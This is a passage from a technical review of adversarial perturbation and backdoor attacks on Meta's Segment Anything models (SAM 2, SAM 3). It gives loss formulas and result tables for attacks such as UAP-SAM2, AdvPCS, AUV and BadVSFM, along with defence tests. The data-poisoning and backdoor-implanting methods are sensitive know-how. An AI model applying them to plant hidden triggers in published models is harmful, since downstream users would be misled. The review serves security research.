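The signs of the last two losses follow the paper's description. The paper's printed formulas have the opposite signs, and minimising them would make the attacked frames more similar to the clean frames and to each other.

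The memory loss compares features from the image encoder, not the contents of SAM 2's memory, and relies on the damage reaching the memory later. It may also conflict with using a universal pattern, because adding the same strong pattern to two frames tends to make their features more similar. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless report that similarity to the first frame and to neighbouring frames falls as an attacked video goes on, which they call an avalanche effect.

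The attack was tested on six test sets: three video datasets and still frames taken from each. The video tests used 100 clips of 15 frames. The table gives the mIoU with the true masks, in per cent, for the smallest SAM 2 at 10/255. Without an attack, the average mIoU was above 76%. The "best older attack" is whichever of seven adapted methods lowered the mIoU most in that test.

| Test set | Made with points: best older attack | Made with points: UAP-SAM2 | Made with boxes: best older attack | Made with boxes: UAP-SAM2 |
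|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS, video | 42.59 | 37.03 | 49.39 | 45.17 |
| DAVIS, video | 52.34 | 42.47 | 53.66 | 49.03 |
| MOSE, video | 50.80 | 33.67 | 53.51 | 49.13 |
| YouTube-VOS, stills | 50.05 | 27.54 | 56.12 | 52.07 |
| DAVIS, stills | 48.56 | 48.45 | 50.05 | 44.51 |
| MOSE, stills | 53.52 | 50.13 | 53.57 | 61.63 |

The columns refer to the prompts used to make the pattern. The test always used a point, so the table doesn't show how well SAM 2 resists the attack when the user draws a box.

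UAP-SAM2 was the strongest attack on every video dataset, though a general method for universal patterns came within six points of it on YouTube-VOS. Its results on still images were mixed. On DAVIS, it only tied with an older attack when the patterns were made with point prompts, and on MOSE, S-RA and VOSPGD (an attack on earlier video models) both did more damage when the patterns were made with box prompts.

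The lowest score in the table is above 27%, so objects rarely vanished completely. Against a pattern made from points, SAM 2.1 averaged 49.00% on video, compared with 37.72% for the smallest SAM 2. Its average on still images was lower, at 39.17%, although Zhou and colleagues say that their attack is always stronger on video. They tested only small versions of SAM 2.

### Spoiling only the first frame

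Zhou and colleagues concluded that attacks on the first frame have limited effect, but later work contradicts this. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) attacked the largest SAM 2.1 model on 100 videos of up to 100 frames each. The user's prompt is a mask in the first frame. The table shows the average J&F in per cent. J&F is a standard video score, the mean of mask overlap and outline accuracy.

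| Attack | First frame only, ε = 4/255 | Same pattern on every frame, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.15 | 87.15 |
| DarkSAM | 57.57 | 72.75 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 33.36 | 58.67 |
| VOSPGD | 24.52 | not tested |
| DistractAttack | 19.56 | 50.97 |

Gebremedhin and colleagues adapted all the methods to make a separate pattern for each video, so these scores aren't comparable with those for universal patterns. Every attack they tested both ways did more damage when it altered one frame than when it altered all of them, even with half the budget. A pattern for one frame can fit that frame exactly instead of having to work on up to 100 different ones. SAM 2 also keeps the first frame in memory permanently, so it compares every later frame, even a clean one, with a corrupted record of the object. The earlier test had reused the first frame's pattern on all the later frames, and its attack was already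 weak on SAM 2.

DistractAttack, their own method, tries to move the mask onto something else in the scene. It runs SAM 2.1 on the clean and attacked videos side by side and looks for distractors, meaning regions that compete with the target. It uses three clues:

- the region's features resemble the target's more than they resemble the background's;
- one of the decoder's rejected masks covers the region;
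- the decoder's attention drifts to the region when the video is under attack.

The attack records up to ten recurring distractors. It then lowers the mask scores on the target, raises them on the distractors and pulls the target's features towards those of the distractors. With the first loss alone, the first-frame attack left a J&F of 47.83% instead of 19.56%.

The first-frame attack mostly causes empty masks. In a separate tracking test, SAM 2.1 returned an empty mask on 65.73% of the frames in which the target was visible, and a mask that missed the target entirely on 9.28%. With a pattern on every frame, the figures were 15.77% and 10.83%.

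The first-frame attack is also more practical than most. DistractAttack normally searches 20 later frames for distractors, but an attacker with only the first frame would still have reduced J&F to 22.00%.

### SAM 3's presence decision

SAM 3 gave attackers a new target, the presence probability, which scales every candidate mask's own probability. In theory, an attacker who pushes it below the cut-off of 0.5 removes every mask at once.

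Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, attacks this decision along with the masks and the image features. It learns one pattern from photographs paired with phrases for things that they really show:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[0.5\,L_{\text{score}}+0.15\,L_{\text{area}}+0.5\,L_{\text{dice}}-D_{\text{feat}}\Big]$$

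Here $t$ is a phrase that matches photograph $x$. The first term penalises the ten highest final scores $s_i$ wherever they exceed a margin $m_s$:

$$L_{\text{score}}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i\in\text{top 10}}\max(s_i-m_s,\,0)$$

Since $s_i$ is the product of the two probabilities, the attack can lower it by reducing whichever probability is easier to change. $L_{\text{area}}$ is the average share of the image that the three highest-scoring masks cover, so reducing it shrinks masks that survive the cut-off. A small mask could still lie on the right object, so $L_{\text{dice}}$ also penalises overlap with SAM 3's masks on the clean image. $D_{\text{feat}}$ measures how far the image features move, relative to their original size, and the minus sign makes the attack increase it.

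Wang and colleagues trained the pattern on 100 images with up to four phrases each, at a budget of 8/255. They tested it on 100 images at a time from five datasets. The table gives the masks' average precision in per cent. UMI-GRAT is Xia and colleagues' attack on models built on SAM, adapted here to make a universal pattern.

| Attack | SACo-Gold | LVIS | RefCOCO | PhraseCut | OpenImages | Mean |
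|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.68 | 64.00 | 57.30 | 34.34 | 75.85 | 59.43 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 57.30 | 61.07 | 56.63 | 34.58 | 74.50 | 56.82 |
| UMI-GRAT | 23.97 | 31.83 | 19.13 | 10.01 | 23.87 | 21.76 |
| UCD | 18.69 | 30.51 | 13.77 | 9.44 | 21.23 | 18.73 |

UCD also lowered SAM 3's cgF1 from 50.32% to 20.49%. But UMI-GRAT, which has no loss for phrases or presence, came within about three points of UCD on average precision. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the individual losses, removing the feature term weakened UCD the most. SAM 3's image encoder therefore appears to be its main weakness, as it was in SAM.

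Another test weakens the case for a single point of failure. When the attack targeted the presence probability alone, the average precision was 57.34%, barely below the clean score. At this budget, the universal pattern evidently failed to push the presence probability below 0.5 on most images, since hardly any masks would have survived if it had. Targeting only the candidates' own probabilities gave 37.45%, and targeting the product of the two gave 18.73%.

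Training on phrases helped much more. The attack left an average precision of 46.00% when trained with one phrase per image and 18.73% when trained with four. Randomly exchanging the phrases between images gave 27.71%, so the benefit comes partly from variety and partly from phrases that match the image. Training on a grid of points instead of phrases gave 26% to 28%.

The finished pattern also worked on SAM 3.1, a later release, lowering its average precision from 45.75% to 13.66%. The pattern did much less damage on video. When Wang and colleagues added it only to the first of 15 frames, average precision on the other 14 fell by 4.00 points. When they added it to the first 14, average precision on the last frame fell by 10.36 points. However, a universal pattern trained on photographs is a poor test of first-frame attacks. SAM 3 can also search for a phrase again in later frames, which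 may help it recover.

### AdvPCS and the prompts that are hardest to attack

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (September 2026) introduced AdvPCS, an attack meant to work whether the user gives SAM 3 a point, a box or a phrase. The researchers first ran S-RA, UAD and UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3 and found that the attacks that lowered its presence confidence most also damaged its masks most. This correlation across three attacks doesn't show that one effect causes the other, since damaged image features could cause both.

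AdvPCS trains on all three kinds of prompt together. For each kind $j$ it prepares a set of candidates $C_j$ and uses the one that currently resists the attack best. In simplified form, with $r$ as SAM 3's confidence that the object is there, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j}\;\max_{p\in C_j}\;r(x+\delta,\,p)$$

A language model writes several candidate phrases with similar meanings. The candidate points lie towards the left, centre and right of the object, and the candidate boxes are the standard box and versions 15% and 30% larger. The reasoning is that a pattern that defeats the prompt with the highest confidence should also defeat the easier ones.

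With these prompts, the attack pushes both the presence score and the individual candidate scores towards −4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 1%. Box prompts were harder to attack, so their candidate scores count five times as much. Another loss term penalises differences between the probabilities for the three kinds of prompt, to keep the pattern from working on only one of them.

For video, AdvPCS also attacks what SAM 3 remembers. Let $\Delta o_i$ be the change from one frame to the next in the object pointer, a compact summary of the tracked object, and $\Delta m_i$ the change in the memory features. The attack minimises

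$$\pi_i=\cos\big(\Delta o_i^{\text{adv}},\,\Delta o_i^{\text{clean}}\big)+\cos\big(\Delta m_i^{\text{adv}},\,\Delta m_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

UAP-SAM2 makes neighbouring attacked frames differ from each other, while AdvPCS makes the memory change in a different direction than it would on the clean video.

The researchers trained every attack on SA-Co, the dataset behind SAM 3, at 10/255. They tested the attacks with phrase prompts on SA-Co, and with point and box prompts on YouTube-VOS, MOSE and DAVIS. The table gives SAM 3's average mIoU in per cent over these seven tests.

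| Attack | Video | Stills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.74 | 81.65 |
| S-RA | 40.02 | 23.01 |
| UAD | 32.31 | 27.15 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 29.83 | 11.58 |
| AdvPCS | 18.33 | 2.49 |

The older attacks still worked on SAM 3 when they were recomputed on it. Even S-RA, which dates from 2024 and wasn't designed for phrases or video, nearly halved the video score. For phrases, AdvPCS reduced the mIoU on SA-Co videos to zero, a small improvement on UAP-SAM2, which had already reduced it to 1.18%.

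Box prompts on video were the most robust to AdvPCS, with an mIoU of 39.62% on YouTube-VOS and 41.13% on DAVIS, compared with 6.29% and 7.89% for point prompts. Adding points helped a little, raising the average mIoU for point prompts on video from 7.45% with one point to 20.58% with four.

### Conflicting results for UAP-SAM2

The two papers on SAM 3 report very different results for UAP-SAM2. It lowered average precision by less than three points in Wang and colleagues' tests, but lowered mIoU on still images by 70 points in the AdvPCS tests. The tests used different metrics, datasets and perturbation budgets (8/255 and 10/255). A larger budget can make an attack much stronger. UCD reduced average precision to 56.73% at 4/255 and to 18.73% at 8/255.

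Training time is probably the larger factor. Wang and colleagues trained every attack for only 200 updates, making one pass through 100 images with two updates per image. Training in the AdvPCS paper took 15 passes through 1,500 frames, or 22,500 updates if each frame gives one. A schedule that suits UCD may have stopped UAP-SAM2 long before it found a good pattern. The weak scores for older attacks in Wang and colleagues' table are therefore poor evidence that SAM 3 resists them.

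### Attacking the memory directly

A paper presenting a newer attack on SAM 3 supports the higher estimate of UAP-SAM2's strength, at least for point prompts. In *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) retrained UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3 for ten epochs at 10/255. On DAVIS videos, UAP-SAM2 lowered J&F from 72.1% to 23.9% when the user gave a point, but when the user gave a full mask of the object, SAM 3 still scored 55.4%, down from 92.2%.

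The researchers attribute this weakness to SAM 3's memory encoder, which receives the continuous scores behind the mask rather than the finished mask of ones and zeros. An attack can push all the scores below the threshold, so that the mask is empty, and still leave a faint trace of the object in them. SAM 3 then saves the trace and can recover the object later.

Their attack, AUV, removes the trace from the memory itself. Let $E$ be the memory of the clean first frame, $\tilde{E}$ the memory of the attacked one and $E^{\emptyset}$ the memory that the clean frame would leave with an empty mask. For $n$ numbers in the memory, the loss on the first frame is

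$$L_{\text{init}}=\frac{\|\tilde{E}-E^{\emptyset}\|_2^2}{n}+\exp\Big(-\frac{10\,\|\tilde{E}-E\|_2^2}{n}\Big)$$

The first term pulls the memory towards a scene with no object, and the second pushes it away from the correct memory. On later frames, AUV takes the features that SAM 3 has combined with its memory and reduces their variation across the image, so that no location stands out as the target.

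AUV lowered J&F on DAVIS to 8.4% with a mask prompt and 7.1% with a point prompt. This result requires both losses. With a mask prompt, training only on first frames lowered J&F to 26.2%, and training only on later frames lowered it to 28.9%. The attack also lasts longer than earlier ones, cutting the score by at least half on 89.2% of the frames that SAM 3 had been tracking successfully, compared with 35.9% for UAP-SAM2.

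One pattern works for every kind of prompt because the memory hardly depends on the prompt. For the same object, the memories from a point, a box and a mask had cosine similarities of at least 0.98, compared with about 0.61 to 0.86 for features inside the decoder. Even a pattern trained only with mask prompts reduced cgF1 for phrase prompts to between 0.1% and 1.9% on three sets of videos.

### Comparing the generations

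Shen and colleagues also provide the closest comparison between SAM 2 and SAM 3. They attacked both models with the same procedure, a budget of 10/255 and a mask prompt on the first frame. The scores are percentages before and after the attack, measured by J&F or, on YouTube-VOS, its close equivalent.

| Model | DAVIS | YouTube-VOS | MOSE | MOSEv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2.1, smallest | 88.8 → 17.8 | 87.4 → 25.0 | 71.6 → 24.5 | 45.9 → 20.6 |
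| SAM 2.1, medium-sized (B+) | 89.0 → 12.1 | 88.0 → 19.2 | 73.6 → 23.2 | 46.0 → 26.5 |
| SAM 3 | 92.2 → 8.4 | 89.7 → 14.0 | 78.4 → 21.1 | 60.3 → 24.6 |

SAM 3 is the most accurate of the three models on clean video, but under attack it scores lowest on every dataset except MOSEv2. The differences under attack are small on the two MOSE datasets, and the researchers tested AUV's design mainly on SAM 3, which may have made the attack more effective against that model. Still, the results don't suggest that SAM 3 is harder to break than the older models.

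The closest comparison of SAM and SAM 2 is Zhou and colleagues' first test of DarkSAM, which used the same budget on both models. SAM 2 resisted DarkSAM better, but the test doesn't show whether it would resist an attack of equal quality designed for it. None of these papers tests one attack on SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3 with the same prompts, budget and metric, so their results can't be used to rank the models by robustness.

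## Backdoors and visual triggers

A backdoor is already in the model's weights when the victim starts using the model. Unlike the faint perturbations in the earlier attacks, the trigger that activates it can be plainly visible, such as a cartoon sticker in the corner of a photograph, because nobody has a reason to suspect the sticker.

### Where a backdoor gets in

A downloaded model can contain a backdoor. The original SAM does poorly on some specialised tasks, such as finding camouflaged animals, so people fine-tune it and publish the new versions. In *BadSAM*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who publishes a customised SAM, advertises its performance and hides its backdoor. Users would find it hard to check for a backdoor. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* that publishers in sensitive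 fields typically release only the weights, on sites such as Hugging Face, and keep the training videos private.

A backdoor can also enter through training data. In *ConSeg* (2025), an attack on conventional segmentation models, the attacker has no access to the model and puts altered images and annotations online. Anyone who adds them to a fine-tuning set unknowingly plants the backdoor.

An attacker who publishes a model has much more control than one who only supplies data. The publisher chooses which layers to train and which loss to use, and can test the backdoor before release. The data supplier has to hope that the victim's ordinary training will teach the model to connect the trigger with the mask. The strongest documented attack on SAM 2 depends on having a publisher's level of control.

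### Poisoned pairs and how to measure their effect

A clean training pair for a camouflage model might consist of a photograph of an insect on bark and a mask that covers the insect. To make a poisoned pair, the attacker pastes a small icon into the corner of such a photograph and replaces the mask with one that covers only the icon. The model then trains on both kinds of pair:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_t}L\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y^t\big)$$

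Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_c$ for the clean pairs and $D_t$ for the pairs the attacker alters. $T$ adds the trigger to an image, and $y^t$ is the attacker's mask. The first sum keeps the model working normally, and the second trains the backdoor into it. The poisoning rate is the share of altered pairs in the training set, so 100 altered pairs out of 1,000 is a rate of 10%.

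Clean accuracy is the backdoored model's score on test images without the trigger, measured with a standard metric such as mIoU. Comparing it with the score of the same model trained only on clean data is useful because a large drop could reveal the attack.

The attack success rate (ASR) is harder to compare. When the attacker wants the object to vanish, Zhang, Sun and colleagues count a video frame as a success only if its mask is completely empty. When the attacker wants a particular shape, they report the average IoU with that shape. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR as the share of targeted pixels that receive the attacker's label. If a trigger removes 900 of the 1,000 object pixels in every test image, the ASR is 90% when counting pixels but 0% when counting empty masks.

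*UnSeg* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) poisons training data without planting a backdoor. It uses SAM to protect images from people who would train segmentation models on them without permission. SAM's weights stay frozen, and three trainable vectors are added to its decoder, which then produces faint noise, limited to 8/255, for any object the owner marks. The noise makes the training task too easy, so a model trained on the protected images relies on the noise, learns little about the objects and does badly on ordinary images. The paper reports a 92% drop in performance on one COCO task, in which a model has to outline each object separately. A backdoored model, by contrast, works normally until its input contains the trigger.

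### BadSAM

Guan and colleagues made the first backdoored version of SAM. They added adapters to SAM's ViT-B version and fine-tuned it to find camouflaged objects in the CAMO dataset. They put a Hello Kitty-style icon in the lower right corner of 10% of the training images and replaced the masks for those images with ones that covered only the icon. The icon's width and height were 15% of the image's.

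The table gives their results. Structural similarity, the E-measure and the weighted F-measure measure how closely two masks agree, with a maximum of 1. For the triggered images, Guan and colleagues compared the model's mask with the icon's outline, so a high score means the attack worked.

| Model and test images | Structural similarity | E-measure | Weighted F-measure | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
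| Clean adapter model, clean images | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BadSAM, clean images | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| BadSAM, triggered images | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

On clean images, the backdoored model did about as well as the clean model. On triggered images, it outlined the icon more accurately than it had outlined the camouflaged animals, as expected, since the icon always looks the same and sits in the same place. The error of 0.01 is weak evidence of this accuracy, because the icon fills at most 2.25% of the image and even an empty mask would have an error of no more than about 0.02. The F-measure is better evidence, because an empty mask would score zero on it.

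Guan and colleagues didn't run the clean adapter model on the triggered images as a control, so the scores don't show how much of the behaviour comes from the poisoning. A clean model might also segment the bright icon, at least sometimes, because it is probably the most conspicuous thing in a photograph of a camouflaged animal.

The 2024 version of *BadSAM*, a two-page student abstract at AAAI, presents the work as preliminary. It covers one dataset, one encoder size and one trigger, reports no attack success rate and tests no defence. The 2023 version describes training only the added layers, while the 2024 version describes training the decoder too, yet the scores that appear in both are identical. *BadSAM* shows that ordinary data poisoning can probably implant a backdoor in a customised SAM, but it does not measure how reliably.

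An attacker could put the trigger for a promptable model in the prompt instead of the image. Moskalenko and colleagues list BadSAM as a method in which a particular prompt produces a mask chosen in advance. This seems to be a mistake, because both versions of BadSAM put the trigger in the image. The two later backdoors for SAM 2 do the same, so none of the three attacks tests whether a prompt can work as a trigger. An attacker would also have to be sure that the victim will use the chosen prompt, which is hard with a click but might be easier with a phrase in SAM 3.

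### BadSeg and the search for a better trigger

Guan and colleagues chose their icon by hand. BadSeg, a method by Zhang, Tian and colleagues, finds an effective trigger automatically, using a surrogate model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's. The attacker never sees the victim's model and only poisons part of its training data. BadSeg was built for conventional segmentation models, which give every pixel a label such as "car" or "road".

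The attacker first trains the surrogate on whatever similar images are available. BadSeg then chooses the trigger's shape, size, position, number of copies and intensity from a short list of options for each. The shapes, for example, are a circle, a square, a triangle and a Batman logo. Gradient descent can't directly choose between a circle and a square, so BadSeg gives every option a weight and works with a mixture:

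$$\eta_i=\frac{\exp\big((G_i+\log\xi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((G_j+\log\xi_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $\xi_i$ is the current probability of option $i$, $G_i$ is random noise and $\eta_i$ is the option's weight in the mixture. The temperature $\tau$ starts high, so several options contribute, and falls until one option has nearly all the weight. Because the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, the attacker can adjust the probabilities by gradient descent to reduce the surrogate's loss on the attacker's masks. At the end, BadSeg keeps the most probable option for each property.

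The search for a trigger to make cars disappear into the road selected a single circle at the centre of the car, one-eighth as wide as the car and with an intensity of 0.4. On BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes, this trigger had an ASR of 94.28% against ConvNeXt-T, a conventional model. Position mattered most in the follow-up tests. A trigger at a random place on the car reached 88.85%, and one beside the car only 70.14%. The Batman logo (94.64%) and a larger circle (95.16%) did slightly better than the chosen circle. These figures contradict the claim by Zhang, Tian and colleagues that the optimised settings consistently perform best. A sensible trigger chosen by hand might have worked about as well.

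They also compared BadSeg with *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which places a logo near the object instead of on it and reached 83.14%. Much of BadSeg's lead may come from putting the trigger on the object. The poisoning rate for these results appears to be 20%. At a rate of 5%, BadSeg's ASR for cars was 87.94%.

SAM gives its masks no labels, so Zhang, Tian and colleagues changed the attack's goal. They kept the surrogate and the trigger search, but altered the training masks so that the trigger would either distort the object's mask, erase it, or add a mask where there is no object. They attacked the smallest SAM 2 model, which the paper calls SAM. The test images came from LabPicsV1, a set of 2,187 photographs of chemistry experiments, mostly with transparent vessels.

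| Effect of the trigger | Distorted mask | Erased mask | Invented mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR (%) | 91.34 | 90.82 | 91.66 |

Even the weakest of the three attacks had an attack success rate (ASR) of about 91%, and the differences between them are too small to matter. But these three rates are almost the only evidence for the SAM version. The paper claims that the attacks preserve the model's usefulness but gives no clean accuracy for SAM 2. It also doesn't give the poisoning rate for this experiment or define when a distorted mask counts as a success. If the ASR is measured per pixel, as in the rest of the paper, 90.82% for erasure could mean that most masks lost most of their pixels, rather than that 90.82% of the masks vanished.

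### Why ordinary poisoning fails on SAM 2

Zhang, Sun and colleagues had much less success with data poisoning. They fine-tuned SAM 2 with its medium-sized encoder (B+) on two video datasets, DAVIS and LVOS, and tried four established triggers:

- BadNet adds a solid square of 40 by 40 pixels in the lower right corner.
- Blended mixes a faint random texture into a square in the same corner.
- WaNet slightly warps the whole frame.
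- FIBA changes the frame's coarse brightness patterns.

Each trigger was meant to make the object disappear, and the poisoning rate was 5%. With a point prompt, the attack success rate (ASR) on DAVIS was between 3.4% and 4.0%, hardly more than the 2.1% of frames for which a clean model returned an empty mask. The ASR was zero with box and mask prompts on DAVIS and in all tests on LVOS.

To find out why, Zhang, Sun and colleagues compared the gradients that clean and triggered versions of a frame produce in the image encoder. If the encoder were learning to treat the two versions differently, their gradients should often point in opposite directions. Under BadNet training, only 4.8% of the pairs had opposing gradients, and the average cosine similarity was positive, at about 0.27. The encoder's attention also stayed on the same parts of the scene with or without the trigger square. They conclude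 that the normal segmentation task dominates the training. The prompt still directs the decoder to the real object, and the encoder never learns to represent the trigger separately.

The gradients alone don't prove this explanation, since they could be a result of the failed attack rather than its cause. A later experiment supports it better. Training only the decoder to return empty masks for triggered frames gave an ASR of 3.9% with point prompts, while training only the encoder to separate triggered frames from clean ones gave 94.4%. The attacker therefore has to change the encoder.

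BadSAM and BadSeg, which use ordinary poisoned data, seem to contradict this failure. But BadSAM's attack was easier because it used a higher poisoning rate, its model had a single fixed task, and its target was the outline of a real, visible icon. An empty mask is probably harder to teach because a prompt implies that there is an object to find.

BadSeg is harder to reconcile, since it also attacked SAM 2 and one of its goals was an empty mask. Counting pixels instead of empty frames could explain part of the gap. BadSeg also works on still images and, at least in its driving experiments, puts the trigger on the object, where the prompt directs the model's attention, whereas BadNet puts its square in a corner. The published details of BadSeg's SAM experiment are too sparse to settle this, so it is uncertain whether an attacker can reliably backdoor SAM 2 by poisoning training data alone.

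### BadVSFM

Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead consider an attacker who trains and publishes the model. Their method, BadVSFM, first fine-tunes a clean reference model, then makes the backdoored model in two stages.

The first stage changes only the image encoder $\phi$. Let $\phi'$ be the reference model's encoder, and let $D_t$ now contain frames with the trigger already added:

$$L_1=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi'(x_{\text{target}})\|_2^2+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_c}\,\|\phi(x)-\phi'(x)\|_2^2$$

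The first term gives every triggered frame the features of one fixed picture, $x_{\text{target}}$. The second keeps the features of clean frames unchanged. After this stage, the features of a triggered frame contain little information about the object the user wants to segment.

The second stage freezes the encoder and changes only the mask decoder $g$. For a prompt $r$ and a target mask $q$, which is normally empty, the loss is

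$$L_2=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t,\,r}\Big[\operatorname{BCE}\big(g(\phi(x),r),\,q\big)+\operatorname{Dice}\big(g(\phi(x),r),\,q\big)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_c,\,r}\,\big\|g(\phi(x),r)-g'(\phi(x),r)\big\|_2^2$$

BCE and Dice are standard losses for masks. BCE is computed pixel by pixel, and Dice is computed from the overlap between masks. The attack trains with points, boxes and masks as prompts so that triggered frames produce the target mask with each prompt type. The last term trains the new decoder to match the output of the reference decoder $g'$ on clean frames.

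With the BadNet trigger and point prompts on DAVIS, the first stage alone gave a high ASR but a clean mIoU of only 0.389. Adding the second stage raised the clean mIoU to 0.556 and kept the ASR at 93.0%, so it mainly restores the normal segmentation that the first stage degrades. It also raised the ASR for mask prompts from 39.5% to 48.3%. Using either mask loss without the other reduced the ASR for box prompts from 92.2% to below 65%. Changing the relative weights of the attack and clean terms in the two stages made little difference. The procedure took 167 minutes on DAVIS, compared with 98 for ordinary fine-tuning.

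### Results by prompt

The next table gives the ASR on DAVIS at 5% poisoning. The first number in each cell is for ordinary poisoned training, and the second is for BadVSFM with the same trigger. Every test frame contained the trigger.

| Trigger | Point prompt (%) | Box prompt (%) | Mask prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 3.5 → 93.0 | 0.0 → 92.2 | 0.0 → 48.3 |
| Blended | 3.4 → 95.3 | 0.0 → 94.1 | 0.0 → 66.1 |
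| FIBA | 4.0 → 64.9 | 0.0 → 52.2 | 0.0 → 26.3 |
| WaNet | 3.5 → 85.5 | 0.0 → 87.0 | 0.0 → 43.6 |

The results on LVOS were within about four percentage points of these. The two local triggers, BadNet and Blended, worked best with point prompts. FIBA, which makes a subtler change across the whole frame, was clearly the weakest.

Mask prompts offer some protection because the user gives SAM 2 the object's exact outline in the first frame. An attacker can partly overcome this by poisoning more data. With the BadNet trigger, the ASR for mask prompts was 47.2% at a poisoning rate of 2% and 74.3% at 15%. For point prompts, the ASR was already 91.5% at 2%.

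Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that BadVSFM largely preserves clean accuracy. This is true compared with ordinary backdoors, which reduced clean accuracy by similar amounts and failed as attacks, but less so compared with a clean model. With the BadNet trigger on DAVIS, clean mIoU fell from 0.642 to 0.556 for point prompts, from 0.902 to 0.852 for boxes and from 0.909 to 0.895 for masks. The drops on LVOS were smaller, and with mask prompts the backdoored model scored slightly higher than the clean one.

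J&F, the combined score for video, fell further on DAVIS, from 0.526 to 0.377 with point prompts. However, the reported J&F scores don't fit the paper's formula, which averages the mIoU with a second overlap score that can never be lower than the mIoU. J&F therefore couldn't be lower than the mIoU either, but every reported J&F score is. The researchers may have printed the wrong definition and used the standard measure in place of the second overlap score, which would rate the accuracy of the outline. On either measure, someone who clicks on objects and has a clean model for comparison might notice that the backdoored model is worse.

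The attack also worked on four models derived from SAM 2. On DAVIS with point prompts, it reached 93.2% on EdgeTAM, a version for phones, and 92.3% on SAM2-Long, which is designed for long videos. With mask prompts, it reached 88.6% on BioSAM2 and 59.3% on MedSAM2. Both are medical models, but Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested them on ordinary videos, so the results are weak evidence of how the attack would perform on scans.

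BadVSFM can also make the model output a mask of a chosen shape. When the target was a circle in the middle of the frame, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.0% with point prompts, 38.0% with box prompts and 14.7% with mask prompts. These figures are average overlaps with the circle, so they aren't comparable with the share of empty frames. Some of the overlap could be accidental, because objects in videos are often near the middle.

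### Where the trigger goes and what it can be

BadVSFM depends much less on the trigger's position than BadSeg's attack on cars does. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried the BadNet square in each corner, in the centre and at random positions. The ASR stayed between 92.8% and 95.4% for point prompts, between 88.5% and 92.5% for boxes and between 46.0% and 48.3% for masks. The clean scores differ between positions, which suggests that they trained a separate model for each. If so, the corner results don't show that a trigger learned in one corner would work in another. The random positions are more informative because the model can't rely on the square being in a particular place.

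The trigger can also be an everyday object. The researchers edited a leaf, a traffic cone or a baseball into the lower left of the frames, where it looks like part of the scene. With point prompts, the ASR was 93.7% for the leaf, 91.3% for the cone and 92.2% for the baseball, and the clean mIoU was between 0.550 and 0.570. Such a trigger would be harder to spot in the training images than a coloured square.

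An everyday trigger might reveal the attack to the model's owner, though, because a model that loses its target whenever a traffic cone appears would soon fail on ordinary streets. The paper doesn't report how the model responds to other cones or to similar objects. All the tests used digital editing, not real objects placed in front of a camera.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues altered the frames after adding the BadNet square to approximate real conditions. Changes in brightness or colour hardly affected the attack. The ASR with point prompts in this test was 91.8% before any alteration. It fell to 76.4% when the square was half its usual size, to 73.8% when motion blur affected part of the frame and to 68.1% when something covered three quarters of the square.

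Strong JPEG compression raised the ASR for mask prompts from 42.7% to as much as 76.1%. Some of this increase may not come from the backdoor, because compression this strong could make SAM 2 lose the object by itself, and the test includes no clean model to rule that out. Still, the experiment suggests that compression would do little against a visible square trigger, though it might weaken the faint patterns used in test-time attacks.

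### Backdoor defences tried on SAM 2

*Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation* describes two kinds of backdoor defence. Training-time defences try to produce a clean model from poisoned data, while repair methods try to remove the backdoor from a finished model using some clean data. Other defences check users' images for triggers. Someone who has downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have its training data, so they can only repair the model or screen its inputs.

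Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried five defences on the SAM 2 model that they had backdoored with BadVSFM and the BadNet trigger:

- Fine-tuning trains the model for ten more epochs on clean data, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor.
- Pruning removes channels from the last convolutional layer.
- PGBD uses typical activation patterns, called prototypes, to correct the model's internal activations.
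- Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned samples by the statistical traces they leave in the model's features.
- STRIP disturbs each input and flags it if the output stays unusually stable.

The table gives their results on DAVIS for point, box and mask prompts, in that order. A successful defence would lower the ASR and keep the clean mIoU high.

| Defence | ASR (%) | Clean mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0 / 92.2 / 48.3 | 0.556 / 0.852 / 0.895 |
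| Fine-tuning, 1% of the data | 97.4 / 90.8 / 49.3 | 0.655 / 0.860 / 0.891 |
| Fine-tuning, 5% of the data | 97.9 / 98.3 / 44.4 | 0.778 / 0.810 / 0.886 |
| Fine-tuning, 10% of the data | 97.8 / 98.4 / 44.1 | 0.784 / 0.804 / 0.885 |
| Pruning, 5 channels | 91.5 / 92.3 / 46.7 | 0.544 / 0.850 / 0.894 |
| Pruning, 15 channels | 92.9 / 92.3 / 47.7 | 0.537 / 0.844 / 0.888 |
| Pruning, 30 channels | 98.2 / 96.6 / 42.4 | 0.538 / 0.843 / 0.888 |
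| PGBD | 91.5 / 91.9 / 45.3 | 0.544 / 0.847 / 0.895 |
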